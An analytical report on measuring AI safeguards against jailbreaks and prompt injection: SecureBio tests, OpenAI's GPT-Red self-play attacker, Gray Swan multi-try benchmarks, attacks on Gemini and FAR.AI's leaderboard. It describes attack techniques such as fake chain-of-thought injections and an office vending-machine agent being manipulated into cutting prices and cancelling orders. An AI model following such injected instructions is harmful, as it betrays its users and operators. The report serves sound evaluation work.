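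SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested whether models refuse harmful biology requests and answer harmless ones. With safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It answered 95.3% of the harmless ones, compared with 99% for Sol. Even without safeguards, Astra refused over 97% of the biology attacks in OpenAI's static set, but that figure and the 82.9% estimate different probabilities, because SecureBio chose different requests and decided for itself which were harmful. SecureBio has also noted that the answers a model gives can vary a lot in how dangerous they are.

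OpenAI writes in the Astra card that, for universal jailbreaks, "it is likely that some such jailbreaks will exist" for any model of this type, and that it aims to make an attacker "spend considerable time and effort" finding one. OpenAI therefore claims that Astra is hard to jailbreak, but not that it is safe against every determined attacker.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary published alongside the card, is less careful. It says that Astra is "significantly more robust than its predecessors", citing offline tests and a program of jailbreak testing that it describes as rigorous. This is well supported as a comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, but the claim doesn't specify an attacker, and a reader who stops there could take it as a promise about all attacks. A later sentence in the same paragraph is better because it limits the claim to "jailbreaks found in previous testing periods".

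### A regression in GPT-6.2 Astra

Results for one version of a model may not hold for the next. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers GPT-6 Astra's successor, which OpenAI released on November 17. SecureBio tested versions of the new model with and without safeguards on a benchmark of requests for help evading biosecurity screening. With the separate classifiers switched off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused these requests, although a comparable version of GPT-6 Astra had refused them.

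SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request on the benchmark. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the classifiers would have made up for the model's failures. Testing each layer separately is useful because a test of the whole system would have missed this weakness. The updated version's perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI knew by then which task the model had failed. A model can learn to refuse one kind of request without becoming more likely to refuse others.

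### GPT-Red

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) reports that "commonly used robustness evaluations have already been saturated" by the company's latest models, so OpenAI trained a better attacker. Human red-teamers still found weaknesses, but they worked too slowly to supply the large number of varied attacks that training requires.

GPT-Red is a language model that attacks other models. Like a human red-teamer, it sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again. OpenAI trained it by *self-play*, in which attacker and defenders learn at the same time:

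1. OpenAI sets up a scenario with a threat model, which fixes what GPT-Red may control, such as an email, a banner on a web page or part of a file, and what counts as a successful attack.
2. GPT-Red attacks a varied group of defending models, which are trying to complete ordinary tasks.
3. GPT-Red earns a reward when it causes a genuine failure. The defenders earn one for resisting and finishing their task, so they gain nothing by simply refusing to work.
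4. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find stronger and more varied attacks.

Training GPT-Red used as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest training runs of this type. OpenAI keeps it for internal use because it would be just as useful to criminals.

Most of the published results concern prompt injection. OpenAI uses the term broadly, to include "direct" attacks, in which users try to override the instructions of the company running the system. In a recreation of an earlier public contest, GPT-Red found successful attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. The scenarios differed from those in GPT-Red's training. OpenAI does not say how many attempts each side had, so the comparison may not be meaningful. Still, the result is striking because people outdid the automated search in the 2025 contest run by Nasr and colleagues.

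GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation and then used its attacks on the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

Training with GPT-Red's attacks seems to have helped a great deal. An early version of GPT-Red found a trick that OpenAI calls "fake chain-of-thought", which makes the attacker's text look like the target model's own earlier reasoning. The trick worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1, but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had trained with GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. OpenAI checked that the model's general abilities had not suffered and that it did not refuse more legitimate requests.

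The 0.05% figure has the same weakness as the 91.5% figure. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on held-out scenarios, but the attacker was GPT-Red, which had also produced the model's training data. GPT-Red could revise its prompts during an attack, but its own training had ended, so it had not learned from GPT-5.6 Sol's new defences. The figure measures how well the model withstands GPT-Red as it was in July. Testing the model against determined attackers would require resuming GPT-Red's training against the finished model, as researchers did with KataGo's attacker.

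The Astra card shows that the 0.05% is a poor guide to performance against other attacks. Two months later, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% of the high-risk biology jailbreaks written by GPT-Red and similar attackers. Refusing to help with a biological weapon is a different task from resisting a user who wants to override a company's instructions, and OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-Red's prompt injections.

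GPT-Red gives OpenAI a supply of new attacks, so it no longer has to rely on a list of attacks that no longer challenge its models. It also makes it easier to attack each new model directly, which provides the kind of evidence needed to support the stronger claims. OpenAI plans to train more powerful versions and to keep using human and outside red-teamers. It also reports that, as it scaled up self-play, it "found new threats that can break existing models".

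## Prompt-injection results by number of attempts

An attacker who hides instructions in emails or web pages can usually try more than once, so some developers report how often attacks succeed within a given number of tries. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, gives rates of 0.1% for one try, 0.7% for ten and 1.0% for fifteen. Any conclusion from these figures about a determined attacker depends on who made the attacks and whether the successes fall on a few targets or many.

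### Who made the attacks

The figures come from a benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan, which built it with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and with model developers. In each of its 37 scenarios, an AI agent writes code, uses software tools or operates a computer through the screen, and encounters a hidden instruction to do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data or sending money.

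Contestants wrote the attacks in public competitions against leading models. Gray Swan removed duplicates and kept 1,804 attacks that worked on many of the models, so the set is stronger than a random sample of contest entries. But the attacks are static, and nobody adapted them to Fable 5.1. Anthropic explains that models targeted in the competitions usually score worse because contestants tailored their attacks to them, and it leaves those models out of its comparison. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means that no model in it faced attacks written for that model.

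The rates also depend on the version of the benchmark. When Opus 5 came out, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 tries. In the Fable 5.1 card, the rate for Opus 5 is 4.8%. Anthropic had meanwhile added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, but it had also begun testing with classifiers that pass some requests to an older model, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase.

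### What independent tries would predict

If all tries were independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance of at least one success in k tries would be 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the one-try success rate. The table compares that prediction with the reported rates. It includes an earlier Anthropic model from November 2025. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that model's results for up to 100 tries.

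| Model | 1 try | 10 tries: reported | 10 tries: predicted | Most tries: reported | Most tries: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38.2% | 63.0% (100 tries) | 99.2% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 5.8% | 6.5% (15 tries) | 8.6% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 3.9% | 4.8% (15 tries) | 5.8% |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 1.0% (15 tries) | 1.0% |

Fable 5.1's one-try rate in the table is more exact than the rounded 0.1% because Anthropic also reports the count, five successes in 7,124 runs. The prediction fits, but five successes are too few to show whether some scenarios are much weaker than others. For Opus 5 and Fable 5, the reported rate at 15 tries is below the prediction even after allowing for rounding. For Opus 4.5, the formula predicts that an attacker with 100 tries would almost always succeed, but in fact more than a third of attackers would still have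 failed.

### Three systems with the same one-try rate

The gap arises when some targets, meaning tasks on which someone might attack a system, are easier to break than others. Suppose three systems each fail on 1% of single attempts. In system A, every target fails 1% of the time. In system B, half the targets fail 2% of the time and the other half never fail. In system C, 1% of targets always fail and the rest never do. The table shows the share of targets that an attacker breaks at least once.

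| Tries per target | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% | 1% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 50% | 1% |

A one-try test cannot distinguish these systems, and even ten tries barely distinguish A from B. The systems also need different fixes. Limiting the number of tries would protect users of system A but would not help with system C, whose developer needs to find and fix the few targets that always fail.

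System A is the worst case for a given average failure rate, as long as tries on the same target are independent. When failure rates differ between targets, more of the attacker's successes fall on targets that have already failed, so fewer targets fail overall. An attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than the formula predicts.

Opus 4.5's results look like those of system B. If 63% of targets failed on about 7.5% of tries and the rest never failed, an attacker would succeed on 4.7% of targets in one try, 34% in ten and 63% in a hundred, close to all three reported figures. Other patterns might also fit. For example, the remaining 37% of targets might fail once in 10,000 tries, which a test of 100 tries would almost never detect.

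The relevant figure depends on the attacker's aim. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes without caring whose assistant reads it. If those inboxes are typical targets, each of the three systems would give the attacker about ten victims, so the one-try rate is the right measure. If the attacker wants one particular company's files, the relevant figure is how often that company's assistant will fail over many tries.

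A developer that publishes only the one-try rate does not answer the second question. According to VentureBeat, the only prompt-injection result in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 was a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. The model's predecessor had scored 0.998. A score of 0.963 is a failure rate of 3.7%, which could mean that ten independent tries break between 3.7% and 31% of targets.

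### Two hundred tries per scenario

Anthropic also warns in the Fable 5.1 card that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security", so it reports results from Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan that gets 200 tries at each scenario. Gray Swan trains Shade on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it on the newest ones without further training. Shade has therefore adapted to the scenarios but not to Fable 5.1's weaknesses. OpenAI's GPT-Red has the same limitation.

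Anthropic reports both the share of attempts that succeed and the number of scenarios with at least one success. The results below are for models that reason before answering, without the probes Anthropic uses to detect injections. The last column shows how many scenarios would have at least one success if every attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed.

| Model and task | Successful tries | Scenarios broken | Predicted |
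|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, coding | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 40 |
| Opus 5, coding | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 40 |
| Sonnet 5, coding | 0.30% | 7 of 40 | 18 |
| Fable 5, computer use | 2.50% | 6 of 14 | 14 |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.18% | 1 of 14 | 4 |
| Fable 5.1, computer use | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 |

In computer-use tests, Shade succeeded five times against Opus 5, all in one scenario, and twice against Fable 5.1, in two scenarios. Fable 5.1 looks safer when measured by attempts, while Opus 5 looks safer when measured by scenarios. Anthropic sensibly treats the difference as noise.

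Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of Shade, for longer and on more varied attacks. On the same 40 coding scenarios, with the same 200 tries, it succeeded in 90.93% of tries against Opus 5, up from 2.68% for the old version, and succeeded at least once in every scenario. Against Fable 5.1 it succeeded in 56.87% of tries. This reversed the models' ranking, since Opus 5 had looked more robust than Fable 5.1 against the old version. The stronger attacker changed the results far more than a few extra tries would have.

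Anthropic's probes cut the stronger attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% of tries to 12.80%, but the attacker still broke 36 scenarios, down from 38. The probes would stop most attacks in a mass mailing, but they gave little protection to any one target against someone with 200 tries. Opus 4.6 showed a milder version of this pattern in an earlier computer-use test. VentureBeat reports that an attacker broke through by the 200th try 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

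Fable 5.1's coding results mostly measure an older model, Opus 4.8. When Fable 5.1's classifiers detect a possible cybersecurity request, they pass it to Opus 4.8, which answered 95% of requests in the first Shade test and about 64% in the second. Every successful attack was on a request that Opus 4.8 answered. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests itself in the first test and 2,826 in the second, and no attack on those requests succeeded. The published rates are still the right ones for customers, because they use the combined system.

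Anthropic calls this threat model deliberately permissive, because real attackers seldom know the exact task in advance and risk detection each time they try. These constraints are a good reason not to treat 38 out of 40 as a forecast of real attacks, but they are less reassuring for popular products, because an attacker can buy the same product and practise on it in private.

The most reassuring results are for browser use. Anthropic developed attacks against Opus 4.7, then tried them on Fable 5.1 ten times in each of 110 test environments. Without safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 tries succeeded, in 10 environments. With "auto mode", Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, none did. An earlier result of this kind, no successes in 129 scenarios, led The Decoder to suggest in its headline that Opus 5 "may have solved" the problem. By the 3/n rule, that result is consistent with a failure rate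 of up to 2.3% in similar scenarios, and it sets no limit on the rate for other kinds of attack.

Extra attempts can also help little when the attacker adapts. AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, ran automated jailbreaks against Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Attacks that rewrote their prompts after a refusal usually either succeeded within one or two revisions or failed, much as in system C. Static disguises, such as ciphers and role-play templates, succeeded at most 0.2% of the time in about 50,000 attempts.

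### Forecasting the riskiest prompt

A tester has to try each target many times to find out how failures are spread. Jones and colleagues do this for individual prompts. They define a prompt's *elicitation probability* as the chance that the model's answer shows a particular behaviour, such as giving instructions for making chlorine gas. A prompt that the model nearly always refuses may still produce the behaviour about once in a thousand attempts.

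Larger samples of prompts contain riskier ones. Jones and colleagues estimate how risky with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each of m test prompts.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. For the ten highest scores, fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
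4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n and convert the score back into a probability. This is the forecast for the riskiest of n prompts.

Using a straight line means assuming that the highest scores follow a Gumbel distribution, one of three forms that the extremes of large samples tend towards. Under that assumption, −ln p shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. Suppose that one prompt in 100 has a p of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 0.1%. Then −ln p has fallen from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 3.89, so the riskiest of 100,000 prompts should succeed about 2% of the time, even though a test of 1,000 prompts would probably have found nothing much above 0.1%.

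Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts asking how to make it. They used samples of 100, 500 or 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 powers of ten), so some forecasts were far off. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. A forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

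In most of these experiments, the behaviour was one specific sentence, whose probability the researchers could read directly from the model. They also ran a smaller, more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 or more answers to each prompt and looking for a key word such as the name of an ingredient. In 75% of cases in that test, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt would work more than half the time.

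The forecasts hold only if later prompts resemble the test prompts, which Jones and colleagues hope will often be true. Their method could use the old Shade attacker's results to forecast the results of many more attacks from it. It could not have predicted the rise from 2.68% to 90.93% against Opus 5, because the stronger attacks came from a different distribution. Jones and colleagues note that searching for failures directly also has problems, since a search can find failures too rare to occur in practice and miss others by looking in the wrong place.

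### Counting computation instead of tries

The effort in one try varies widely. A contestant's try is one message, while a single run of the automated attack GCG can take 256,000 queries. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) therefore measures attacks by the computation they use, in FLOPs (basic arithmetic operations). For each limit on the number of queries, it records the share of trials in which the attack has succeeded and the average computation per trial. A trial adds no more computation once the attack succeeds. Plotting these two values as the limit rises one query at a time gives a *risk-compute curve*.

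The paper summarises each curve with two numbers. One is the average computation an attack needs to succeed in half of the trials. The other, *average efficiency*, is the area under the curve divided by the largest average computation on it.

Suppose two attacks both succeed in 60% of trials after 10 units of computation. The first attack's success rate rises steadily to 60% over the first unit and stays there, while the second's rises steadily over all 10 units. The first reaches 50% after 0.83 units and the second after 8.3, so the second needs ten times as much computation to reach that rate. Their average efficiencies are 57% and 30%.

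*Risk Under Pressure* describes average efficiency as the risk an attacker gains per unit of computation, but dividing the area under the curve by the computation gives the curve's average height, which depends on where the tester stops. If both attacks continued to 100 units without further success, their average efficiencies would be 59.7% and 57%, a small gap for a tenfold difference in computation. The computation needed for 50% success would not change, so it is a better measure for comparing attacks.

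It has a different drawback, because a robust system may never reach 50%. Fable 5.1's curve on the Gray Swan benchmark is at 1% after 15 tries. *Risk Under Pressure* allows testers to choose another threshold, and for severe harms they would need a much lower one. Measuring computation also leaves out human work, since a contestant may spend days on an attack that the target model processes in a few seconds.

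### Adapted and unadapted attacks on Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Google DeepMind, 2025) measures how much an attacker gains by adapting to a defence. It reports tests of three automated attacks on Gemini 2.0 with various defences added, before and after the attacks were adapted to the defence. Actor Critic and TAP use a language model to rewrite the injection, while Beam Search adds random fragments of text. The table gives the success rates against Spotlighting and against in-context learning, which shows the model examples of injections.

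| Attack | In-context learning, unadapted | In-context learning, adapted | Spotlighting, unadapted | Spotlighting, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor Critic | 46.2% | 59.8% | 18.0% | 82.4% |
| Beam Search | 34.4% | 66.6% | 13.0% | 64.8% |
| TAP | 67.6% | 98.4% | 75.2% | 82.2% |

On average, the three unadapted attacks succeed 35% of the time against Spotlighting and 49% against in-context learning. After adaptation, the averages are 76% and 75%, so Spotlighting's apparent advantage came from the choice of attacks.

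Even without adaptation, a defense's performance against one attack is a poor guide to its performance against another. A classifier that screened retrieved material held Beam Search to a 0.4% success rate, but Actor Critic succeeded 68.2% of the time. A simple warning to the model did much better, with success rates between 0.2% and 5.8% for the three unadapted attacks. Those rates may not hold against adapted attacks, since Spotlighting's 13.0% and 18.0% also looked respectable before the attackers adapted.

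The researchers also recorded how many queries each attack used. After adaptation, Actor Critic used 3,640 queries against Spotlighting, down from 31,720, and its success rate rose from 18.0% to 82.4%.

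## Public rankings of model safeguards

Developers usually compare a model's safeguards with those of its predecessor, as *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out, so their system cards rarely show which company's model is hardest to jailbreak. Outside groups have started to run the same attacks on several companies' models and publish rankings. FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, released in July 2026, comes with an unusually full account of its methods. FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for two of the four models it ranked and none for the other two. Because it tried only a small, static sample from a very large set of attacks, the jailbreaks it found are stronger evidence about a model's safeguards than its failure to find any.

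### How FAR.AI built its attacks

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, broke known jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks:

- 23 core strategies carry the harmful request, for instance inside a document that the model has to complete.
- 21 augmentations add persuasion, such as a false claim of authority.
- 17 transforms change the form of the text, for instance by encoding it or turning it into an image.
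- 6 follow-ups are fixed messages that the attacker sends after the model's first answer.

Most of the building blocks come from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Timm and colleagues rewrote them because developers patch the exact wording of popular jailbreaks. The rewriting makes the leaderboard a harder test than a list of old prompts.

A *variant* combines one core strategy with any set of augmentations, at most one transform and an optional follow-up. There are more than 100 million valid combinations, and FAR.AI tested 1,500. Software picked 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced red-teamer built the other 500 from combinations that tend to work in practice. Each group covers the 23 core strategies roughly evenly.

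The attacks are meant to elicit answers to 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half the requests are for dangerous technical details, with no stated motive. In the other half, the harmful purpose is plain. Outside specialists reviewed only the requests with no stated motive. They disagreed most about the chemical and explosives requests, some of which might have legitimate uses.

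Timm and colleagues call a variant a universal jailbreak if it works on at least 75% of the requests in a domain. Testing every variant on every request would have taken over two million conversations for the four models, so they narrowed the field in three stages:

1. Run each variant on 8 requests per domain. It advances in that domain if at least 4 succeed.
2. Run it on 24 new requests from the same domain. It advances if at least 12 succeed.
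3. Run it on all 72. It counts as universal if at least 54 succeed.

The early stages rarely discard a good jailbreak. A variant that works exactly 75% of the time has about a 3% chance of failing the first stage.

### Random and expert choices from the same attacks

The table shows how many variants were universal jailbreaks in at least one domain.

| Model | Random, out of 1,000 | Expert, out of 500 |
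|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Both columns use the same building blocks, requests and grader, and differ only in how the combinations were chosen. The expert's combinations succeeded 12 times as often as the random ones against Grok and 26 times as often against Gemini. The expert relied on a few building blocks that usually help, while many random combinations included blocks that had no effect or weakened the attack. A headline could accurately give Grok's failure rate as 6% or 77%, but neither figure is the chance that a particular attacker would succeed.

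Timm and colleagues found that random sampling exposed the same weak points as the expert. When they ranked the ten combinations of model and domain for Grok and Gemini by average attack success under each sampling method, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Random sampling is therefore a good way to find where these models are weak, but it doesn't reliably estimate how often a skilled person can break them.

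The correlation excludes Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it provides little evidence about them. It also can't reveal weaknesses that neither method could reach, because the expert and the software used the same 67 building blocks.

### What zero in 1,000 allows

By the 3/n rule, finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random variants is consistent with a rate of up to 0.3% among variants drawn the same way. If FAR.AI had sampled uniformly from 100 million combinations, up to 300,000 of them could still be universal jailbreaks.

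FAR.AI's procedure gave each core strategy an equal share of the sample regardless of how many combinations the strategy allows, so the sampling was not uniform. The 0.3% limit still applies to variants drawn by this procedure, but the 300,000 figure is only an illustration. Each core strategy also appears in only about 43 random variants, and 43 failures in a row are consistent with a success rate of nearly 7% for that strategy.

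The expert's 500 failures make the result for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol more convincing. If the expert's choices would raise the success rate on these models at least twelvefold, as they did on Grok, and if the 500 variants are treated as a random sample of what the expert might choose, then random variants would succeed less than about 0.05% of the time. But these techniques can defeat Grok, and the twelvefold gain may not carry over to models that resist them.

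A model with no universal jailbreak can still give some harmful answers, because a variant that worked on 70% of the requests in a domain would not count as universal. FAR.AI also sent each model the 360 requests ten times each without any jailbreak. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of them at least once, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each answered one. Those single answers could be grading errors, because there were 3,600 chances for a mistake per model. Fable 5 answered none, because Anthropic's servers blocked every request before the model generated a response.

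### Jailbreaks that the grader missed

FAR.AI used GPT-5.4-mini to grade how fully each answer complied, how relevant it was to the request and how much of a list of harmful details it contained. An answer counted as harmful only if it passed all three tests. This guards against a common mistake in jailbreak research, counting an answer as harmful just because it begins by agreeing to help.

Timm and colleagues checked the grader against human judgements of 600 answers. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the safe answers and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. At these error rates, if the errors were spread evenly, a variant that really worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fall short of the threshold. It would need a true success rate of 98% to score 75%.

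The grader missed a third of the real jailbreaks in biology, so if its errors were spread evenly across variants, even a perfect variant would score only 67% there on average. The errors can't be spread that evenly, because FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for both Grok and Gemini on explosives, where the grader missed 27% of jailbreaks and a perfect variant would average 73%. The best variants probably elicit fuller answers, which the grader detects more easily, but the counts are still likely to be too low.

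Timm and colleagues argue that these misses do not affect the comparison between models. The miss rates were similar for Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.7%) and Grok 4.3 (23.0%). They also checked 200 answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and found no real jailbreaks. That suggests jailbreaks of those models were rare, but it leaves the grader's miss rate for them unknown.

### The price of a jailbreak

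FAR.AI's best-known figures are the average costs of finding a universal jailbreak, $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI divided the cost of its random search on each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which implies that it spent about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini.

An attacker may need only one jailbreak, and 63 successes may include many versions of the same idea. In an appendix, Timm and colleagues therefore estimate the cost for an attacker who stops at the first success. This attacker tries each variant on 8 requests, discards it if fewer than half succeed, and tests the survivors on 103 requests in total. That number is large enough to distinguish a variant that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. The expected cost is

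cost = price per query × queries per variant × variants tried × redundancy

The number of queries per variant is 8 + 95s, where s is the average chance that a variant passes the first screen. The number of variants tried is the size of the pool divided by the number expected to pass both tests. The redundancy factor is 1 if the successful variants share no building blocks, and it rises as they share more.

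| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

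The order of the models is stable, but the dollar amounts vary. If the attacker skips the first screen and tests every variant in full, the cost in the same four domains rises to between $719 and $954 for Grok and between $1,900 and $6,200 for Gemini. The order of the domains can also change. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives $24 as the cost of breaking Grok in its weakest domain, cyber, but in the table cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok failed. Many of the cyber jailbreaks may have been close variations on one idea, and the simple average does not account for that similarity.

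When no variant succeeds, the formula divides by zero. Timm and colleagues then apply the 3/n rule and assume that three variants would have succeeded. For 1,000 variants, this means an average of 333 tries per success. They conclude with 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. But the calculation gives a lower bound on average spending, and an individual attacker could spend less. If one variant in 333 works, an attacker has a 63% chance of finding one within 333 tries.

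The figure is also doubtful. Timm and colleagues give the same $14,200 for every model and domain without a universal jailbreak, and for attackers with and without the first screen. But by their formula, if almost no variant passes the screen, the attacker uses about 8 queries per variant instead of 103, and the limit falls to roughly $1,100. The $14,200 is better read as a sign that FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak than as a measured price.

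These amounts exclude the work of building the toolkit. Timm and colleagues say that for attackers without it, the estimates allow a relative comparison "but not an absolute price". The limit also applies only to random search. On Grok, an expert needed far fewer tries per success, which would lower the cost accordingly.

### Why FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks

Every attack on the leaderboard is static, and even the wording of follow-up messages does not depend on the model's answer. Timm and colleagues excluded adaptive attacks because each one requires its own search against the live system. They could do this for a few prompts but not for 1,500 variants and 360 requests. They plan to include adaptive attacks in later versions.

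Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive methods "can be particularly effective against the most robust targets", where static attacks stop making progress. Leaving these methods out therefore matters most for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Grok and Gemini have already failed, and stronger attacks could only make their results worse.

FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, does not treat the zeros as proof of security. According to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's notes to a podcast interview with Gleave, a determined expert can break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in weeks. By contrast, FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break a leading open-weight model. Gleave doubted for most of a decade that anyone would solve adversarial robustness, but he now thinks defenders can gain an advantage over people seeking detailed harmful help in a long conversation,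 because the model has to understand the request and keep helping for thousands of words without any monitor noticing.

Adaptive attacks could also change the order of a ranking. In Cisco's *proprietary problems*, a comparison of 15 models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 looked about equally robust to single-message attacks, which succeeded 2.19% and 2.74% of the time. Attacks over several turns succeeded 11.16% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and more than twice as often, 24.68%, against GPT-5.4. For eight of the 15 models, the success rates of the two kinds of attack differed by more than 15 percentage points. Amazon's three Nova models were more robust to the longer attacks than to the single-message ones.

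### A minimum standard and the headlines about it

FAR.AI published the ranking with its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered combination of the listed attacks can reliably get practical help with weapons or hacking from it. FAR.AI based the standard on defences that several developers already use, such as input and output filters, and monitoring of a model's reasoning or internal signals.

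The standard is more useful for rejecting models than for approving them. Timm and colleagues write, "Meeting this Minimal Standard does not guarantee a secure model", and the launch announcement calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". A government could reasonably refuse to buy a model that fails, as the announcement suggests, but it would need other evidence before trusting one that passes.

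Other parts of the announcement are less careful. The average cost of a Grok jailbreak that works in at least one domain is $58, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology with either random or expert variants. Yet the announcement says $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok that worked "across every domain we tested". Gleave attributes the stronger biology safeguards partly to developers having started there and had longer to improve them.

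In the press, Antipov (2026) went further. The article's title, *Инструкция по созданию ядерной бомбы за 58 долларов* ("Instructions for making a nuclear bomb for 58 dollars"), presents the average cost across all five domains as the cost of nuclear bomb instructions. The modelled cost of a jailbreak in Grok's radiological and nuclear domain was $136, and that domain also includes requests about subjects such as reactor incidents and radioactive sources. More importantly, FAR.AI never tested whether anyone could build a weapon from the answers. Its grader checked for specific and relevant details, and Timm and colleagues write that they "do not directly assess accuracy or ultimate uplift", where uplift means how much the answers would help an attacker.

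Jailbroken answers may be less accurate than ordinary ones. The Cognitive Revolution describes an experiment in which jailbreaking a model that had learned to refuse mathematics cut its accuracy by up to 92%. A later study from Anthropic found that the loss almost disappears in newer models. Timm and colleagues are right not to rely on bad answers as a safeguard, but the ranking doesn't show that the answers were good.

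### What other rankings measure

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, ranks models by how much worse they behave under attack. *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes the method. Testers score a model on ordinary harmful requests, then score it again after adding a fixed set of attacks such as role-play, misdirection and encoding. The difference between the two scores is called the "Resilience Gap". In the trial version, the average score of 39 text models fell by 19.81 percentage points under attack, and 35 of them received a lower safety grade.

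The same grader judges both tests, which makes it easier to isolate the effect of the attacks. But a small gap between the two scores does not mean that a model is safe. A model whose score falls from 60% to 55% has a smaller gap than one that falls from 99% to 90%, although the second is much safer under attack. MLCommons presents the benchmark as a response to the lack of measurements of "true operational resilience" against people who try to get around safeguards. A good score against a fixed set of attacks would not establish such resilience.

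The Safety Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, also measures whether models answer harmless requests, which FAR.AI's count of jailbreaks does not. All of FAR.AI's 360 requests are harmful, so a model that refused everything would rank first. Gleave says that a question about how sake ferments was enough for Fable 5's safeguards to pass the conversation to an older model. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on December 1, therefore combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, giving more weight to the refusals.

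A combined score can hide differences in safety. If refusals counted twice as much as harmless answers, a model that refused 90% of harmful requests and answered 90% of harmless ones would score 90. A model that refused 85% and answered 100% would also score 90. A reader who cares about misuse needs the refusal rate by itself.

The index draws on four public tests and one that Artificial Analysis created, which applies "common adversarial techniques". The company says its testing simulates how a motivated person could approach each model, but such a person would also try uncommon techniques and adapt them. The company calls the first version a starting point and plans more sophisticated attacks. The scores also don't compare the models alone, because the company tests commercial models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models without separate safety classifiers.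 This setup is realistic, since anyone who downloads a model can leave the classifiers out.

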